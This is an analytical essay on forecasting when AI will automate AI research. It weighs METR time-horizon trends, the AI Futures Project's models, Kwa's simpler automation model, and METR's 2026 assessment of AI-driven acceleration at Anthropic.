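| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

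Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that pace, AI would manage tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Progress turned out to be faster. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the time until month-long tasks is:

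3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 9.5 months, which is around September 2027

*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would return to a slower pace that year or the next, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year, the same rate the post had described.

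### Noise in the measurements

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By May, METR was warning that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

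Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the sample of people is so small and biased, and the tasks so unrealistic, that the chart provides almost no evidence about the automation of real jobs.

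The doubling time seems less affected by these problems than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could all be 2.3 times too long or too short if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast. An error of that size would shift a forecast by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the present pace. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope of the trend. Such an error could have arisen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

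Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes some easy doublings. Growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has all come from longer tasks, yet the horizon still doubled every 4.2 months on average, rising from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

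The choice of starting year has a larger effect. With the January data, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the slowest trend reaches month-long tasks in July 2028, the middle one in September 2027 and the fastest in February 2027. The November measurements fit the middle trend best.

### From a time horizon to a date

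Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder (AC) needs. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an AC would need an 80% horizon of three years, and Lifland thought it would need about 130 years. METR (2026) points out that it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean. None of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so they can't show whether an AI with that horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

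It is also unclear whether each doubling will keep taking as long as the last. Suppose AI has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and the next doubling takes four months. A working year is 2,000 hours. The table gives the wait in months:

| 80% horizon required | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last |
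|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| 1 year | 24 | 36 | 54 |
| 130 years | 33 | 64 | 144 |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40, months. The forecaster's choice of requirement then has little effect on the forecast date. If doublings get longer instead, the same disagreement about the requirement changes the date by more than nine years.

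Kokotajlo uses a simple model to defend the view that each doubling of AI's time horizon will take less time than the last. Suppose a person makes 1 point of progress per hour on a task. An AI starts with 10 points, because it knows so much, but then gains only half a point per hour. The person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI's rate rises to 0.75, the horizon becomes 40 hours, and at 0.9 it becomes 100. At a rate of 1, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in the AI's rate therefore makes its horizon grow faster than exponentially.

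A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its model disagreed, arguing that an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman because few people do more than ten years of pure software work in a career. The physicist added that the trend could stay exponential well beyond that point, just as chess programs kept improving at a steady pace after they overtook people. Kokotajlo called this view reasonable, and users can choose it in the model by keeping the doublings constant and lowering the requirement.

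### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, simulates the research behind the trend instead of extending the trend into the future. The trend could change if the supply of chips and staff grows more slowly or if AI takes over more of the research.

The model starts from yearly forecasts of how many researchers and how much computing power a leading developer will have. It simulates how these resources produce better algorithms, then multiplies the algorithms' efficiency by the computing power used in training to get **effective compute**. This is the amount of computing power a developer would need to train an equally capable AI with the algorithms of a fixed date. If each year training runs use 2.6 times as much computing power and algorithms become five times as efficient, effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

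Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do, and the developer has an AC when effective compute reaches a threshold. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon an AC would need, and the model calculated the effective compute required to reach it.

AI coders also help the developer run experiments faster. This leads to better algorithms and more effective compute, which let AI take over more of the coding. The feedback loop is slowed because experiments also need computing power and each improvement in algorithms is harder to find than the last. After the AC milestone, the model also tracks AI's research taste, which speeds up the research further. The group runs the simulation many times with inputs drawn from the ranges it considers plausible, and the resulting dates form the forecast.

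If a rival follows the leader's path six months behind, a forecaster can add six months to each of the leader's milestone dates. A rival with half the computing power would progress more slowly than the leader, so the forecaster should rerun the simulation with that company's own inputs.

### Forecasting from uplift

By August 2026 the group had come to see time horizons as a weak basis for forecasts, because people could defend almost any time horizon as the requirement for an AC. It now gives the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group's work, and especially to coding uplift. The uplift an AC would provide is easier to estimate, because an AC is defined in terms of how much a developer gains from AI.

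The group explained the method with a version that has only three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI adds.) If T is the doubling time:

Months until AC = T × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

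5 × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months, which is mid-2028

There is little evidence for these inputs. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo settled on five because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

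The formula shows which of these disagreements matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast, so this method avoids the worst problem with time horizons. The forecast depends much more on present uplift, which nobody has measured well. Employees probably overestimate it, but if they always exaggerate the AI's contribution by the same factor, their answers still give the right doubling time.

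In the full model, growth speeds up near the AC milestone, partly because algorithms improve faster as AI does more of the work. The model also allows for slower growth in chips and staff. A third method extrapolates the leading developer's revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses what a developer's revenue would be when it reached the AC milestone.

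Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. I give that agreement only a little weight because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The group also admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

### How the forecast moved

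In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the AC milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032. In early April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

One reason was a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They had data on three new models, all of which continued the rapid growth since 2024, and they had switched to METR's January task set. Part of the change came from the new task set rather than from new progress, because it shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days.

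The other main reason was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon an AC would need from three years to one. The update also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the group did.

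Others who follow these trends were also surprised that winter. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who had moved from biological anchors to METR's benchmarks, made forecasts for 2026. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

The August update changed the method far more than the dates, which moved slightly earlier. The forecasters still adjusted the model's output. Lifland placed his forecast somewhat later than the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo said in November, after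 new evidence from inside Anthropic, that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to come in 2027 after all.

### A simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one can outweigh all the others: the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing it alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

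Kwa's alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, leaves out time horizons and has eight parameters. It appeared in February 2026. AI automates a share f of the tasks in AI research, and people do the rest. People are always the bottleneck, so automating half the tasks makes research labour go twice as far, and automating 99% makes it go 100 times as far. The improvement in algorithms over time, S′, is:

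S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from extra labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Effective compute is C × S, and it determines the share of tasks that AI can automate:

f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows.

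A rough version of the forecast can be worked out by hand from the middle of Kwa's ranges. If f was 37.5% in January 2026, f/(1 − f) was 0.6. For f to reach 99%, that ratio must rise 165-fold, to 99. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full model also accounts for slower growth in chips and staff after 2029 and for automation speeding up the research, and its median is 2032.

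This forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's mid-2028 than it looks, because Kwa's target of 99% automation is harder. Kokotajlo's estimate treated an uplift of 20 as enough for an AC, which corresponds to 95% automation in Kwa's model. By the same rough calculation, effective compute reaches the level for 95% almost two years before the level for 99%. If Kwa's target is lowered to 95%, the two forecasts differ by about a year and a half.

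Only two of Kwa's parameters, v and β, affect the date much, and both have to be unfavourable to push 99% automation past 2036. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it down. LeCun and other critics of present architectures do predict a wall, so I would read the 2032 date as a forecast that assumes the present approach keeps working. Kwa also built and wrote up the model in only about 15 hours, got the inputs largely from other timeline models and by asking around, and couldn't test it on the past because AI automated very little research before 2025.

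### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the group's earlier model for giving substantial weight to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Titotal argued that neither theory nor data justified this curve, and that other curves fit the few available measurements about as well but gave very different dates.

Another complaint was that the forecast hardly depended on its main measurement, which was what AI could already do. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total, whether AI starts with a horizon of an hour or a second.

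The forecasters kept the accelerating curve as a possibility because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length must have an infinite time horizon. At most, this argument shows that the curve must bend upward eventually, not that it has started to or that it will before the AC milestone.

We can now compare the curves with 20 months of new data. Starting from one hour in March 2025, they imply these horizons for November 2026:

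| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48 hours |
| Best measured public model | 27 hours |

The result is closest to a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, which favours titotal's doubts about the acceleration. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the result doesn't rule out the accelerating curve. It is clearer evidence against rejecting short timelines on the basis of the seven-month trend.

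### Benchmarks and real work

In November 2026, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the trend measures the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own staff give it, and Naam used these to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also argued that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

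A constant gap does little damage to a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the present pace. The gap also partly reflects how METR measures task length, as Naam mentions. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours long could be a one-hour task at OpenAI.

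The choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these two points for each date gives a rough picture:

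| Horizon in OpenAI's own work | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon has hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon has grown 2.6-fold in about seven months. In real work, some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as vague instructions or broken tools. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for such problems, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. At 50% success, METR's 27-hour horizon is about twelve times the 2.2-hour one, and the difference between newcomers and experts could explain most of that gap.

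The 50% horizon still appears to grow more slowly on real work, doubling about every five months instead of every 3.6. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the figures understate the progress. If the figures are accurate, however, a 2.2-hour horizon that doubles every five months would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029, almost two years later than on METR's trend. A forecaster who relies on time horizons should give that later date some weight.

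Naam's figures are less of a problem for forecasts based on uplift, because the speedup developers get from AI already reflects how often the AI fails at their real tasks. But if staff misjudge that speedup, their error carries over into the forecast.

Tests that need judgement support Naam's side. For its November report, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. Faisal reports that METR found none of the designs usable, although it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs this kind of judgement, and METR has too few such tasks to measure how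 fast models are improving at them. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore harder to forecast from a trend than that of an Automated Coder.

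## Evidence from inside the developers

Public trends are based on the models that developers release. Outsiders seldom see developers' unreleased models, failed training runs or records of how much faster their staff work with AI. If a developer trains three large models and releases the only one that works, the public doesn't see the two failures.

Information available only inside a developer can matter more to a forecast than all the public evidence. Suppose a project is four years from a milestone at its past rate of progress. An unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones would bring the date forward by three months, but a doubling of the rate would bring it forward by two years.

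Public revenue data can also be misleading about the rate of growth. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a pace of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

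### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed inside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it could use, which included benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency, data on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D met frequently with METR's team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

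Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

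Unreleased models account for part of this result. Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was a single step up, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate.

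### A steeper trend or a jump

Some critics think the step up explains much of the result even with the internal models included. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the philosopher Toby Ord allows for that gain and reads the same scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) got a good fit from a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, but not from a jump alone.

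Ord's reading mainly changes the forecast for next year. The steeper trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. On Ord's reading, about 21 of the past year's 29 points would have come from ordinary growth and 8 from the jump in scale. Growth next year should then be about 21 points instead of 29, unless Anthropic makes another such jump.

The earlier rate is uncertain too. If Anthropic's models had really been improving by 20 points a year, the acceleration would be 29/20, or 1.45. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours says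 almost every version gave about two.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair defence of METR, but it also means outsiders can't settle the argument from what METR published.

### What caused the acceleration

A bigger supply of chips could explain the steeper trend only if Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster, because it was already growing each year in the earlier period. METR, which had the company's compute data, was confident that growth had not sped up. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a developer can put more of a steadily growing supply into one very large run.

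METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It bases this partly on timing, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but doubts that they explain why the acceleration has lasted.

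Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and came away convinced that progress had sped up. He disagrees about the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

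If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to increase R&D compute by the same factor. Labour then accounts for only 55% of the combined effect of labour and compute, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

The formula also shows how much more productive researchers would have to be. Suppose that each year training compute normally grows 2.6-fold and algorithms become five times as efficient, as in the earlier example of effective compute. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast without extra growth in training compute, algorithms must improve about 2.4 times as fast. If R&D compute also follows its previous trend, researchers must become 2.4^(1/0.55), or about five, times as productive. If R&D compute rises along with research labour, a factor of 2.4 is enough.

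Whether AI "caused" the part of the acceleration that came from extra experiments is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic might not have wanted those experiments without AI. Chips cost money and take time to build, which matters for a forecast because an acceleration that depends on rapidly growing R&D compute will slow if the data centers are late.

### What the staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, those using its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

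METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. By the formula above, a true 12-fold gain in labour would make software progress 3.9 times as fast even without more R&D compute, well above the 2.4 times inferred from benchmark scores. Staff had used the newest model only briefly, so some of its effect may not have appeared yet, but it seems more likely that exaggeration explains most of the gap.

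Programmers have exaggerated AI's benefits before. In a trial in early 2025, AI made experienced open-source programmers take 19% longer over their tasks, and METR (2026) notes that the participants' estimates of the effect were quite unreliable. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues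 at METR disagree.

It also isn't always clear what employees mean by the numbers they report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a test for the fourfold gain that staff reported in April. The test is whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who reports a factor of four may be thinking only of the tasks they gave to AI.

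### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks and of forecasts for future models. METR could publish its general conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence.

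Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since rivals would want to copy algorithmic methods, but it applies most strongly to the evidence forecasters would find most useful.

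The redactions matter most for two conclusions, the 80% share and the absence of bottlenecks. METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its final view. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret even the full evidence. Readers therefore have to rely on expert judgement for these conclusions, far more than METR thinks is ideal.

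There are some reasons to trust METR's analysis. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the models for this work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its compute between safety and capabilities. But METR depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

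A careful public statement can leave out a lot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined a lower one.

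Anthropic had also promised stronger security and monitoring if the figure reached two, so it had a reason to stay below that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its two-years-in-one threshold.

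A company preparing to sell shares also has a reason to appear fast. It is hard to say which incentive was stronger. Selective publication is less of a concern for METR's headline finding than for Anthropic's own statements, because METR was free to publish its general conclusions and could presumably have reported finding no acceleration. But Anthropic expected a speedup when it invited METR to look, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not have sped up by the same factor.

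### How the AI Futures Project used the report

Lifland and colleagues published their revision five days after METR's report. They first separated AI's contribution to the speedup from that of other factors. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and they used that figure.

Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, their existing model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. In the scenario AI 2027, a speedup of this size came about five months later.

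The group then filtered the model's simulations, keeping only the futures in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and looked at when those futures reached a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They compared the answer with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
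| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Simulations filtered for a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. It gives July or September, depending on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The automation figures come from Anthropic, which reported that early in the year Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

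The method based on ECI points gives December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate. It gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because all the speedup would have happened within twelve months. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone.

The filtered simulations give the earliest date because they include further automation and usually start with better research taste. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because most simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that.

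Before the report, Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. Afterwards, the whole group thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and now found superintelligence within one or two years much more plausible. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

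The AI Futures Project also looked for the error in its model. The group thinks one of the most likely sources is how the model treats coding AI close to the Automated Coder level. Another clue is that uplift seems to have been rising by a larger factor with each ECI point. The group tried changing both the model's inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

Until the error is found, the filtered date deserves less trust than the model's usual output. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave the speedup a 4% chance, and thinks a better model would have given it 30%. The forecaster's confidence in the old model should fall to:

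(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 55%

METR's measurement could be wrong instead. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the true speedup is 1.2, 36% that it is 1.4 and 4% that it is 1.7. Suppose also that METR would have a 5% chance of reaching its present estimate if the true speedup were 1.2, 20% if it were 1.4 and 50% if it were 1.7. The probability of 1.7 then rises from 4% to only 16%, and 1.4 becomes the most likely value. Filtering only for 1.7 means assuming that METR's estimate is correct. A forecaster should probably filter for several values and weight the results.

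### Research that AI still failed to do

An outside study gave a less impressive picture of AI as a researcher. AI agents have improved on many research benchmarks over the past year, which led some people to think they could soon automate AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that these benchmarks contain only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, but reviewers are overstretched and their verdicts depend partly on luck.

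In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the two papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

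Since neither paper was public, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The authors also knew the subject better than most conference reviewers would. But two papers are a very small sample, and an agent might have done better on others.

### Whether the findings conflict

AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although they saw early signs of such contributions. One researcher credited promising discoveries to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", an account in which the ideas still come from people.

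Suppose engineering takes 70% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 37 (30 + 7), so the researcher gets 2.7 times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, software then improves about 1.7 times as fast, even with no extra R&D compute and no ideas from AI. If engineering took no time at all, that figure would rise only to about 1.9. Going beyond that would require more computing power or AI help with the other 30%, such as choosing questions and interpreting unclear results.

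The failed tests are therefore weak evidence against METR's estimate of present progress. But they are directly relevant to whether an SAR will arrive in 2027, because an SAR has to do the part of research at which these agents failed.

The tests may still understate how capable AI is inside Anthropic, where researchers had newer models and far more computing power. The agents also had only six days, which might not have been enough for many human researchers new to either question.

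The filtered simulations fit this evidence less well. In a typical one, AI has the research taste of the developer's median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with agents making almost no progress on two research questions a few months earlier, unless the internal models are much better. If the speedup came mostly from engineering, the simulations overestimate AI's research taste, and February 2027 is too early for SAR.

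METR's benchmark results can't settle this, because AECI mostly measures tasks with checkable answers, and many of its tests are nearly saturated. The index can also miss real progress. AI's mathematics scores aren't rising much faster than before, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A record of which research tasks AI has taken over would be more informative. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a first list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If developers reported such ratings regularly, outsiders could see whether automation was spreading from engineering to choosing research ideas, and the developers wouldn't have to reveal the ideas themselves.

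## Developers' own target dates and how they turned out

In September 2026, OpenAI reported on a deadline it had set for itself a year earlier, using Epoch AI's list to classify the work its researchers were giving to AI agents. The people who set such target dates know the most about the project, but they also want staff, customers and investors to believe in it.

### OpenAI's two goals

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

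Altman didn't say how likely failure was, so the dates were targets rather than forecasts. A company can sensibly aim for a date it expects to miss. Asked during the livestream when AGI would arrive, he called the term overloaded. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to build the automated researcher and "define what that means".

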